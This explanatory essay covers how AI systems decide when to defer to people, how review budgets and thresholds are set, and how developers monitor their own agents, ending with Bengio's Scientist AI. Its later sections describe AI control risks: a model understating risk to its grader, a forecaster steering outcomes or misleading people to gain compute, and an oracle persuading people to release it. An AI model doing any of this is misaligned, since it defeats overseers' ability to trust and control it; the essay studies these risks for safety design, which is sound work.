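David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced the term "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). They trained a model on the joint loss of the model and the person, which counts the model's error when it decides a case and the person's error plus a penalty when it defers. If the person's expected loss is the same for every case, this reduces to learning when to abstain. In their tests with simulated decision makers, deferring models improved the accuracy or fairness of the whole system, even when the decision makers were inconsistent or biased.

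Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag (2020) found a training method that provably leads to the right rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model. They treat "ask the person" as one more possible answer. The model gives every answer a share of 1, and the penalty for each training example is

−log(share of the correct answer) − r × log(share of "ask")

where r is 1 if the person got that example right and 0 if not. The penalty is lowest on average when the shares are proportional to the probability of each ordinary answer and, for "ask", to the person's chance of being right. For a plain request, these numbers are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.98, which give shares of about 0.45, 0.05 and 0.49, so the model asks. For obscured code they are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.55. The shares are then 0.45, 0.19 and 0.35, and the model decides for itself.

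The method needs a record of what the person decided on each training example, which is expensive to collect and goes out of date when the reviewers change. It also merges the estimate with the threshold, since one model learns both what the answer is and when to ask. Later work partly separates the two. Rajeev Verma and Eric Nalisnick (2022) showed that estimating the person's reliability from the "ask" share can give values above 100%, and they trained separate yes-or-no classifiers to get usable probabilities. Harikrishna Narasimhan and colleagues (2022) added the deferral rule to an already trained model without changing the model. With separate estimates of the machine's and the person's errors, an operator can change the penalty for asking without retraining either estimator.

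### Setting a threshold from held-out data

An engineer can choose a threshold even if the scores aren't calibrated probabilities. The engineer labels a fresh set of cases, measures how much harm would get through at each threshold, and picks the loosest one that keeps harm within a set limit, with some margin for sampling error.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, apply this to AI agents that use tools such as databases and payment systems. An action runs directly, without further checks, if its risk score is below the threshold. Suppose n labelled actions fall below a threshold fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true harm rate among such actions is no more than

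observed rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points. To certify a limit of 5%, the engineer can therefore observe at most 11 harmful actions in 1,000, a rate of about 1.1%.

The margin is easy to underestimate because n counts only the actions that would run directly. If the engineer labels 1,000 actions and half fall below the threshold, the margin grows to 5.5 points, and the engineer can't certify a 5% limit even if none of those 500 actions are harmful. Trying several thresholds also makes a lucky result more likely. For 20 thresholds, ln(20/δ) replaces ln(1/δ) in the formula, and the margin is again 5.5 points at n = 1,000. To certify the 5% limit, the engineer would then need about 1,200 actions below the threshold, none of them harmful.

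This strictness comes partly from the formula, which works for any measure of harm between 0 and 1. If each action is either harmful or harmless, an exact binomial calculation would allow about 38 harmful actions in 1,000.

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, use a different method, conformal risk control, for agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing. They choose the highest threshold at which

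(harmful actions that would run + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

where n now counts every labelled action, including those the system would stop. With 1,000 labelled actions and a 5% limit, up to 49 harmful ones may run.

### What the guarantees cover

CORA's rule looks far more lenient than CASEL's, but the two make different promises.

| | CASEL | CORA |
|---|---|---|
| The limit applies to harm as a share of | Actions that run directly | All proposed actions |
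| How firmly it holds | For at least 95% of calibration samples, if δ = 0.05 | On average over calibration samples and new actions |
| What it assumes | Independent records, drawn from the same distribution as actions in use | Old and new actions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information |

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, the system runs 100 of them, and 40 of those are harmful. This meets CORA's 5% limit because the 40 harmful actions are 4% of all proposals, even though they are 40% of the actions the system ran. Feng and colleagues write that a 1% limit keeps harm to 1% of autonomous actions, but their formula doesn't guarantee that, because it measures harm as a share of all proposals.

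CASEL's limit applies to the actions that run, but it weights each failure by its consequence. If every failure has a consequence of 0.1, a 5% limit allows half of the actions to fail. The limit also covers those actions as a whole, so a subset, such as payments, can be much worse.

Both guarantees fail if the labelled actions don't resemble those in use, for example because of a new app or a new kind of attack. Steps within one task also depend on each other, so Zhang and colleagues calibrate on one randomly chosen step per task. Feng and colleagues keep whole episodes together when they split their data, which reduces the problem but doesn't make the steps exchangeable. They also reweight the data to account for changes such as a different mix of apps, but they don't claim that this restores the exact guarantee. Neither threshold limits harm that builds up over many steps.

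A threshold calibrated on one benchmark can raise far more false alarms on another. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets its thresholds on safe runs, which limits false alarms rather than missed harm. With the same thresholds, the system raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe runs from the benchmark used for calibration and 29.4% of safe runs from another benchmark.

### How CORA and CASEL performed

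In CORA, one model scores each action, and a second decides whether to abort those above the threshold, have the agent reconsider, or ask the user to confirm. On 1,075 held-out actions, the system ran about 90%, and harmful executed actions were 2.42% of the total, under the 5% limit. In a separate test of the second model, the same threshold gave 5.67%, over the limit. The system ran 93% of actions in that test, so the second model probably let some flagged actions through. CORA's guarantee covers only actions that run because they scored below the threshold.

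Feng and colleagues also tested CORA on 150 tasks that involved misuse, malicious on-screen text or likely mistakes. Harmful executed actions made up 4.37% of all steps with CORA, compared with 3.58% for AutoGLM, the underlying agent, alone. But the agent executed 79.8% of steps with CORA and 44.4% without it, so the harmful share of executed steps was lower with CORA, at 5.3% against 6.4%. The paper calls the share of steps executed a "goal achievement rate", but this rate doesn't measure whether the agent completed its task. The researchers did measure task completion on 20 ordinary tasks, and the agent completed 8 with CORA and 6 without it.

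Besides running an action or stopping it, CASEL can check the action automatically, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment), ask the user what they meant, or request approval. It picks the option with the lowest sum of remaining risk and penalties for computing and interruption. For example, with the study's basic penalty settings, if an irreversible action has a consequence of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, CASEL runs it directly when its chance of failure is below about 4%, checks it automatically up to about 11%, and asks a person above that.

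Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 20 random seeds, each with 6,000 tasks of 20 actions. They compared four ways of deciding which actions to scrutinise, all using the same amount of compute.

| Basis for scrutiny | Tasks with a serious failure | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 14.75% | 6.9% |
| Consequence of failure | 4.38% | 13.8% |
| Chance multiplied by consequence | 5.82% | 12.6% |
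| CASEL's comparison of costs | 7.02% | 8.7% |

Uncertainty alone was a poor guide to when a system should ask a person for help. Once the system took consequences into account, the choice was mostly between fewer failures and fewer interruptions. CASEL's method interrupted people less often but did not reduce failures further.

Zhang and colleagues tested the certified threshold separately from that comparison. The true harm rate never exceeded the limit, but the rule needed a lot of data. Even with 40,000 calibration records per seed, it couldn't certify a limit below 1.4%, although the true rate was under 0.5%. All these results depend on made-up figures for how well each kind of scrutiny works, so they don't show how CASEL would do with real agents and reviewers.

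### Why a good ranking may not be enough

A threshold can only select cases that the estimator separates from the rest. Suppose a filter gets 300 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and an estimator sorts the decisions into three groups. The error rate is 15% among the 400 rated least likely to be wrong, 30% among the next 300, and 50% among the last 300. This ranking is informative, but if the company will accept an error rate of at most 10%, no threshold meets that limit, and the filter has to hand every decision to a person.

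*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) trained models to predict whether a safety filter's decision was correct, for services where privacy rules stop anyone from reading users' messages. It used 13 datasets and always tested on one that the model hadn't seen in training. One version worked from a noisy binary fingerprint of each message, so the model never saw the text. Ranking decisions by its predictions cut the average error rate across all levels of abstention by 18% to 35% compared with no ranking. But with a 10% limit on errors, it could keep only 14.4% of one filter's decisions and less than 2% of the decisions from the other two.

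Models that could read the text did better, but the best one for each filter still kept only 24% to 36% of decisions at the same limit. Their probabilities were also badly calibrated on new datasets, with an average gap of at least 20 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Faulkner and colleagues therefore advise choosing thresholds from observed error rates. A company that intends to defer decisions to people should check what share of cases the system can keep at an error rate the company accepts, since an overall ranking score may not show this.

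### A trial in breast cancer screening

The best evidence that a risk score can direct human attention well comes from medicine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers chose this cut-off because cancer becomes sharply more common at a score of 10.

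| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in detection was statistically significant, but the fall in cancers found between screenings was not. In interim results, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. Since every mammogram still needed one reader, this rule could have cut the workload by at most about half.

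The system never decided a case alone, and it assigned second readers based on cancer risk rather than on how uncertain it was. That makes sense if a second opinion is most useful where cancer is most likely. The trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the cut-off for a second reader, because the AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms with scores of 8 to 10.

The right cut-off may change after a software update. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer version of the AI gave 93.5% of cancers detected at screening a score of 10, up from 87.1% with the older version. Moving a system to new hospitals can also change the right cut-off. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers running Google's mammography system at 12 British sites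 had to reset the threshold because the data differed from earlier data.

### The costs of asking

Asking a person takes their time and delays the task, even when there are enough reviewers. How often a system interrupts depends heavily on the cases it handles. CORA called its second model on 0.42% of steps in harmless tasks and 19% of steps in harmful ones. On an outside benchmark, it flagged 76% of risky cases but also 54% of safe ones. A user who has to confirm that many harmless actions may start approving them without checking them.

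People may also rely too much on the machine's opinion. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. A reviewer is there to catch the machine's errors, and one who relies on it this heavily adds little protection against them.

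A deferral rule that ignores how well human review prevents failures will hand decisions to people even when their review doesn't help. CASEL assumes that human approval removes 96% of failures and an automatic check removes 58%. If approval removed only 48%, it would leave more risk than the automatic check and cost more, so the system should never request it. When Zhang and colleagues halved the effectiveness of every kind of scrutiny in their simulation, the share of tasks with a serious failure rose from 7% to 21%.

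The deferral rule should therefore use reviewers' error rate on the cases they actually receive, when they can see the machine's suggestion and have their usual workload. A company can measure this error rate by adding cases with known answers to the reviewers' queue.

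## How does a fixed number of human checks decide which cases get checked?

Deferral rules such as Chow's put no limit on how many cases go to a person. In practice, an organisation's reviewers can check only so many cases a day. The organisation can rank the cases by estimated risk and have the reviewers work down from the top until they run out of time. The action threshold is then the estimated risk of the last case they check.

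Suppose a company's AI agents take 100,000 actions a day and its reviewers can check 200. They check the 200 with the highest estimated risk, which puts the cut-off at the 99.8th percentile. If the agents start taking 200,000 actions a day, with the same mix of actions as before, the cut-off moves to the 99.9th percentile. An action that would have ranked 150th now ranks about 300th, so nobody checks it, even though it is just as dangerous as before.

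Staffing can move the cut-off in the same way. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulates the review of Twitter posts separately for each language. The share of posts that people review depends on how many moderators work in that language, how fast they work and how many posts there are. If moderators can review 5,000 of a million daily posts in one language and 1,000 of a million in another, the cut-off is the 99.5th percentile in the first language and the 99.9th in the second. Two equally hateful posts can therefore be treated differently because of their language.

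Ranking a whole day's actions also means waiting until the day is over. If reviewers have to check actions before they run, the company has to set a cut-off score in advance, based on recent volume, and the number of actions that pass it will vary from day to day. If an average of 200 independent actions pass each day, the reviewers will have too many on almost half of all days. Raising the cut-off so that the average is 175 reduces this to about 3% of days, but leaves some reviewers idle on most other days.

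### The price hidden in a budget

A budget implies a value for catching a harmful action, even if nobody has chosen one. If a check costs $20 and a catch is worth V, checking an action with a probability p of being harmful is worthwhile when

p × V > $20

Suppose the 200th action on the list has a 3% chance of being harmful. At $20 per check, finding one harmful action among cases like this costs $20 / 0.03, or about $670. By stopping there, the company acts as if catching a harmful action were worth about $670. If it would pay $10,000 to catch one, its reviewers should keep checking until the chance of harm falls to 0.2%.

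When the volume of actions doubles, the 200th action is riskier. If it has a 5% chance of being harmful, the implied price of a catch falls to $400. The company now misses catches it used to pay for, although nobody decided that they matter less.

A manager who is thinking of paying for more checks needs the $670 figure, not the average cost per catch. If the 200 checks find 40 harmful actions, the average is only $100, but it includes the easiest catches, which are at the top of the list and which the reviewers already have.

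### When severity and checking costs differ

Ranking by probability makes sense only if the harms are about equally bad and the checks take about the same effort. Suppose there are three kinds of agent action, with many of each waiting for review.

| Action | Chance of harm | Damage if harmful | Expected harm | Time to check | Expected harm per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a web page | 30% | $1,000 | $300 | 10 minutes | $30 |
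| Changing a bill | 10% | $4,000 | $400 | 10 minutes | $40 |
| Changing a database | 5% | $20,000 | $1,000 | 60 minutes | $17 |

Web edits rank first by probability, database changes by expected harm, and bills by expected harm per minute of review. The company should rank by expected harm if it limits the number of checks, and by expected harm per minute if it limits reviewers' time. In an hour, a reviewer can check six bills, which cover $2,400 of expected harm, or one database change, which covers $1,000.

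A study of US tax audits shows how much the choice of ranking can matter. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) used about 71,900 audits that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had carried out on a random sample of taxpayers from 2010 to 2014. Because the sample was random, it included audit results for people the IRS would not normally audit. The researchers trained models on three quarters of the data, then ranked the taxpayers in the remaining quarter and selected the top 0.644%, the average audit rate in those years. The results below are annual estimates for the whole country.

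| Ranked by | Revenue | Audits that found less than $200 owing | Cost of auditors' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of under-reporting, simple linear model | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Probability of under-reporting, random forest | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Expected amount, random forest | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |
| True amount, if the IRS somehow knew it | $29.40 billion | 0% | $0.33 billion |

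When a random forest, which combines many decision trees, ranked people by probability, it was very good at finding those who owed at least $200 more than they had reported, but the sums were mostly small. It recovered only half as much as the simple model, which resembles the IRS's traditional method. Ranking by expected amount brought in more than three times as much revenue, even though almost a quarter of those audits found nothing substantial. So a low rate of false alarms can be a sign that a system is checking the wrong cases.

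Each row has the same number of audits, but ranking by expected amount cost about six times as much as ranking by probability with the same kind of model, because audits of high earners take longer. The extra $0.42 billion brought in an extra $7.17 billion, so it was well spent if the IRS could get the funding. Black and colleagues found that if the IRS had a fixed budget and ranked people by revenue per dollar spent, it would audit low earners almost exclusively, because it can often audit them cheaply by post. This calculation includes the auditors' time but not the hardship for a family that is waiting for a refund to pay its rent. The random audits miss some evasion by high earners, so the study may understate what auditing them would recover.

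Social media companies face a further complication, which is that a harmful post does more damage the longer it stays up. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) models a review queue that estimates harm by multiplying the probability that a post breaks the rules by the views it is likely to get. A post that has already had most of its views can then drop down the queue, since removing it would prevent little. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a measure from work on Meta's system that also includes severity:

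(predicted future views + constant) × severity

Without the constant, a very severe post with no predicted views would score zero. With a constant of 100, a post with a severity of 10 and no predicted views scores 1,000, the same as a post with a severity of 1 and 900 predicted views.

The hate speech simulation uses the logarithm of a post's early engagement, so that a few viral posts don't crowd out more hateful ones. A post with a million interactions has 1,000 times as many as one with a thousand, but its logarithm is only twice as large. If harm grows in proportion to the audience, ranking by the logarithm will leave some of the most damaging posts unchecked. Using the logarithm may still be sensible if early engagement is a poor guide to how far a post will spread.

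### Spending a budget and setting its size

If a company can make 200 checks, and all checks cost the same and all harms are equally severe, it only needs to rank the actions by how likely they are to be harmful. Doubling or squaring every estimated probability would leave the same 200 actions at the top. To decide whether 200 is the right number of checks, though, the company needs to know the actual probability of harm at the cut-off. If its estimator gave the 200th action a 30% chance of being harmful when the true figure was 3%, catching another harmful action would seem to cost $67 instead of $670, and the company would pay for too many checks.

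When severity varies, putting the probabilities in the right order is also not enough to choose which cases to check. Suppose one action has a 40% chance of causing $1,000 of damage and another has a 10% chance of causing $5,000. Their expected harms are $400 and $500, so the second should be checked first. An estimator that squares the probabilities keeps them in the right order, but it outputs 16% and 1%, which makes the expected harms $160 and $50. A reviewer with time for only one check would then check the first action instead of the second.

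A company with poorly calibrated scores can use its reviewers' results to estimate the rate of harmful actions at the cut-off. If it records the results of the last 20 checks each day for 30 days, and 18 of those 600 actions are harmful, the rate is about 3%. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is probably between 2% and 5%, so one more catch would cost between $400 and $1,000. That range may be precise enough to decide whether to hire another reviewer, but the results are weak evidence about actions much further down the list.

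Some researchers would build the budget into the estimator. Vanderschueren and Verdonck (2022), in *A new perspective on classification*, consider a bank whose investigators can check only a small share of card payments. They argue against training a model to classify payments as fraudulent or legitimate, because that training ignores how many payments the investigators can check. Instead, they train a model to maximise the expected profit from its ranking, allowing for a capacity that varies. If the investigators can handle 100 cases on half of all days and 150 on the others, the 120th place in the ranking matters half as much as the first. This is decision-focused learning applied to a queue, so the scores may not help decide whether the budget is big enough.

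### Why some checks should be random

If reviewers only check the top of the list, they learn nothing about the cases below it, which is why the IRS audits some tax returns at random as well as those it selects for risk. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, report that the IRS picks about 15,000 returns a year at random. It uses these audits to estimate total unpaid tax, find new kinds of under-reporting and train one of its risk models. Many other US enforcement agencies also have to ration their audits while accurately estimating how many people break the rules.

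The company with 200 daily checks could use 180 on the top of the list and 20 on actions drawn at random from the other 99,820. It would give up checking the actions ranked 181st to 200th, and if each has a 3% chance of being harmful, it would lose about 0.6 catches a day. After 100 days it would have 2,000 random checks. If two of them turn up harmful actions, the company can estimate that about 0.1% of the unchecked actions, or roughly 100 a day, are harmful. If none do, it can be 95% confident only that the number is below about 150 a day. Showing that the estimator misses almost no harmful actions would take many more random checks.

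Henderson and colleagues tested ways to combine targeted and random audits, using IRS data from 2006 to 2014. Always auditing the returns with the most predicted under-reporting did well on revenue, and random audits did not clearly improve targeting enough to make up for the revenue they gave up. But this approach gave a substantially biased estimate of total under-reporting. Adding a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias but was not guaranteed to remove it.

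The paper's own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, does give that guarantee. It sorts returns into groups by predicted amount and draws more audits from the higher groups, while leaving every return some known chance of selection. Each result then counts in inverse proportion to that chance, so an audit of a return that had a 1 in 5,000 chance stands for 5,000 returns. One setting controls how strongly the draw favours the higher groups. Raising it brings in more revenue but makes the estimate of total under-reporting noisier. The method brought in revenue comparable to that of the other methods.

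A random sample has to include cases estimated to be safe. *QUEST* (2021), a simulator for planning content moderation, includes a procedure in which people check a sample of the posts that classifiers have flagged. Those checks measure how often the classifiers raise false alarms, but measuring how much they miss requires a sample of unflagged posts. Random checks also burden the people who undergo them, and critics of the IRS programme object that these include taxpayers who have done nothing wrong.

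### How AI developers review flagged activity

Research on AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they may be working against their developers, also uses audit budgets. Developers already have to limit how much human reviewers check when monitoring their own agents. In April 2026 Anthropic described a process in which automated monitors flag suspicious activity inside the company, and a second stage filters out common false alarms and selects the most concerning actions. For one monitor, the second stage discards 95% of the flags. Researchers then review about 50 trajectories, or records of what an agent did on a task, by hand each week.

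*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's next report, still puts the figure at about 50 a week. Anthropic doesn't say whether this is a fixed limit or the number that usually gets through the filters. If it is a limit, the cut-off will rise as monitoring expands. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Some of its manual checks don't depend on a model's scores. When its researchers checked the automated scoring of Claude Mythos Preview's training and behavioural tests, they chose a substantial minority of transcripts by random sampling, text searches and similar methods.

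OpenAI's published figures look more like the result of a severity threshold. According to IT Brief UK, the company monitored tens of millions of coding trajectories over five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to its safety and security teams. That is also close to 50 a week, but many of the alerts came from OpenAI's deliberate tests of its own system. With a fixed threshold, more activity would produce more alerts, and the company would need more reviewers.

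Ranking matters even more for conversations with the public, because there are so many of them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation after it responds and give it a priority score for human review. On Claude Fable 5, these self-assessments catch 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a million harmless conversations, a 1% rate would produce 10,000 false alarms, so reviewers need the priority score to know where to start. The percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't measure how much harm both the self-assessments and that classifier miss.

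A check is also worth less if the reviewer gets it wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that some reviewers dismissed flags on faulty training environments (the simulated tasks on which its models practise) as false alarms, which kept those environments in use for longer. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the harmful cases they see, catching one costs about $830 instead of $670.

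A company can respond to a review backlog without raising its cut-off, as Anthropic did with the same environments. A person had to decide on each flagged environment, and by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could vet them. In April it began a freeze of about a month on all changes to the environments in use, and it rebuilt its review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of these environments for problems, and it returned the flagged ones to use only after fixing them.

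## Can an honest predictor with a separate threshold make an AI system safe?

A well-chosen threshold gives little protection if the estimator understates the risks. That could happen when the estimator is a capable AI model, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to produce whatever its grader rewards. Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, is meant to avoid this by training a model only to predict. Separate code compares the model's predictions of harm with a threshold to determine what to release. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build it.

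### A committee of theories

The design grew out of earlier work on how to estimate harm when several theories fit the evidence. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee whose members each have a theory of the world in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the correct member is in the minority, the committee's average prediction of harm may be too low. The highest prediction can't be too low, but it may come from a very implausible theory.

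Suppose there are three theories about an action that an AI agent proposes.

| Theory | Probability given the evidence | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 5% |
| C | 10% | 60% |

The average chance of harm is 8.1%, so a guardrail with a 10% threshold would allow the action. One of the paper's rules instead uses the highest prediction from any sufficiently plausible theory. A theory qualifies if its probability is at least a chosen fraction of the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. With a fraction of 0.2, A and B qualify, and the estimate is 5%. With a fraction of 0.05, C also qualifies, and the estimate rises to 60%. Choosing the fraction is therefore a second decision about caution, made as part of the estimate before anyone applies the threshold.

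Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule never underestimates the true chance of harm if the fraction is smaller than δ times the probability the system initially gave the true theory. If that initial probability was one in a million and δ is 5%, the fraction must be below 1 in 20 million. The system would then have to take some very far-fetched theories into account.

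The rule was tested on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a payout is too high. When the fraction was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When it was close to one, explosions were frequent. Even a guardrail that knew the true probabilities often failed to prevent explosions when its threshold was 10%. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of an explosion, has a 93% chance of causing at least one.

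### How Scientist AI divides the work

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes Scientist AI, a design that answers questions in ordinary language. Language models usually learn to continue text that people wrote, so they may also learn to imitate the writers' goals and deceptions. Scientist AI's training data carry labels that separate facts, such as measurements and proven theorems, from communication acts, which record only that somebody said something. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward is recorded as something the Flat Earth Society said in 2025.

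The model, called the Predictor, learns to explain these records. To explain why someone made a claim, it has to estimate, among other things, the probability that the claim is true. This trains it to estimate whether claims are true even in subjects where the data are mostly opinions. Users can then ask whether something is true, rather than what a person would say about it.

The Predictor is trained to estimate the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a fixed dataset and a set of starting assumptions called the prior. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if it aims at this probability regardless of what effects its answers will have, though an honest Predictor's answers can still be wrong.

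Code called the scaffold decides what to do with the Predictor's answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing that figure, the scaffold has the Predictor estimate the chance of a designated harm if the user gets the answer and if the user doesn't. The estimate if the user gets the answer is 30%, which is far too high, so the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead of the 55%.

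### What the two thresholds limit

The guardrail compares the two estimates as log-odds. A probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. The scaffold withholds an answer when

log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ α

LawZero doesn't give the risk of withholding the toxin answer, so suppose it is 1%. The log-odds are −0.85 for 30% and −4.60 for 1%, a difference of 3.75. With α set to 1, the scaffold withholds the answer.

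Converting back to a probability gives the highest risk that this α allows. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.72, so odds of 1/99 become 0.0275, which is a probability of 0.0275/1.0275, or about 2.7%. The scaffold releases an answer only if the risk is below this limit, which depends heavily on the risk of withholding.

| Risk if withheld | Limit on risk if released, with α = 1 | Largest increase |
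|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.027% | 0.017 percentage points |
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 percentage points |
| 30% | 54% | 24 percentage points |

The rule therefore limits how much an answer multiplies the odds of harm, not how much expected harm it adds. To limit expected harm, a designer would need a different α for each kind of harm and each starting risk.

A second threshold, A_safe, limits the increase in log-odds over the whole deployment, compared with a system that never answers. Suppose α is 0.1, and the system gives 100 answers that each add 0.05 to the log-odds of the same disaster. Each answer passes, but if their effects add up, the total is 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148 and raises a risk of 0.01% to about 1.5%.

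Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that limiting each answer doesn't guarantee that the whole deployment stays within its limit. Someone has to work out how the effects of different answers combine. If the effects add up, an A_safe of 1 spread evenly over 100 answers would allow each answer 0.01.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup correctly, and who could predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. An organisation may face a similar conflict of interest when its own risk estimate determines whether it can release a product. An AI system rewarded for the accuracy of its future forecasts would also have a reason to interfere with the outcomes. Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that such a system might mislead people to get more computing power, or try to make the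 world easier to predict.

Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove this incentive. Developers must not reward a Predictor, or choose one version over another, based on the effects its answers would have once people use them. They train it on a fixed dataset. If they later observe the effects of its answers, they can add those observations to the data for a new Predictor, but they can't use them to select among versions of the current one.

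The Predictor must still forecast the consequences of its answers because the guardrail depends on those forecasts. Training penalises it for misestimating the probability of harm, but never for causing or preventing harm. Only the scaffold acts on the forecasts, using explicit rules that people can audit. These rules also cover answers that would change the outcome they predict.

The formal definition of consequence invariance requires training to treat two futures the same if they differ only in ways that are interchangeable under the prior. Suppose a number starts at zero and moves up or down at random, and the Predictor's answers can influence its direction. If up and down are interchangeable, a consequence-invariant Predictor can't always steer the number towards +5, because it would have to steer towards −5 in the mirror-image case. It could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror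 image, so the protection depends on which symmetries exist. Bengio and colleagues call the requirement strong and say it is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

### Why dangerous Predictors should be rare

Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The paper defines this as one whose use, even with the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of the chosen harm by more than A_safe. Its main theorem states that, at any step of training,

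chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, we group randomly initialised Predictors by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the target. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share in a group. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

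The safety case depends on whether R and C are small, and neither can be calculated in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a disaster occurs only if a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot misjudges 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each error, independently of the others, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

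They argue that C is small because nothing in training rewards harm. Bengio used the board game Go as a comparison in a 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. If only 1 move in 100 is good, the chance of picking 100 good moves at random is 10^(−200). But Go programs find such moves reliably because their training rewards winning. So the rarity of dangerous Predictors is reassuring only if training does not give similar help in finding them.

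The chatbot calculation is also much too optimistic if errors share a cause. If 1% of Predictors in a group couldn't recognise slow manipulation at all, they might make all 10,000 errors, and R would be at least 1%. The paper says that its theorem doesn't assume independence and that the 1% figure is only illustrative. It acknowledges in an appendix that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if the relevant errors barely affect the training loss. Researchers could search a group for dangerous Predictors, and finding many would refute the claim that R is small. The claim could still be false if they found none.

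The paper also offers a simpler result that doesn't depend on C being small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the Bayesian posterior, and the system becomes as safe as one that uses the posterior. This result doesn't establish how safe the system is after any particular amount of training.

### Limits of the safety case

The theorem covers only danger from the Predictor's own misalignment. It doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor. It also measures danger using the posterior, not the true probabilities. If the dataset contains almost no evidence about a new hazard, a perfect Predictor might assign a 0.1% risk to an answer whose true risk is 20%. The safety case therefore depends on the assumption that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the whole deployment within A_safe.

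The posterior also averages over theories, so in the committee example it would give 8.1% even if the minority theory that predicts a 60% risk is correct. The 2026 design relies on a conservative α and on abstaining when uncertainty is high, instead of the earlier paper's rule of taking the highest plausible estimate.

The guardrail is based on the assumption that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which may be false in an emergency. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of dying without advice on a drug dose, and a 45% chance with the system's answer. The answer raises the log-odds of death by about 0.2, so it passes when α is 1. But withholding it would still leave the patient with a 40% chance of dying. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis, and that an agent needs a safe default action to take when the guardrail rejects its plan.

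The design is also unfinished. The paper states what the data labelling must achieve but doesn't provide a complete algorithm for it.

### Objections and replies

Researchers have long worried that an oracle, an AI system restricted to answering questions, could still cause harm. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that even a perfectly contained oracle can affect the world through its answers, and might persuade people to release it. One of the paper's designs therefore lets the oracle choose only from a short list of answers that are probably safe. Scientist AI can answer far more questions, but it relies on training to stop the Predictor from developing goals. If that training fails, the guardrail may fail too, because it uses the same Predictor.

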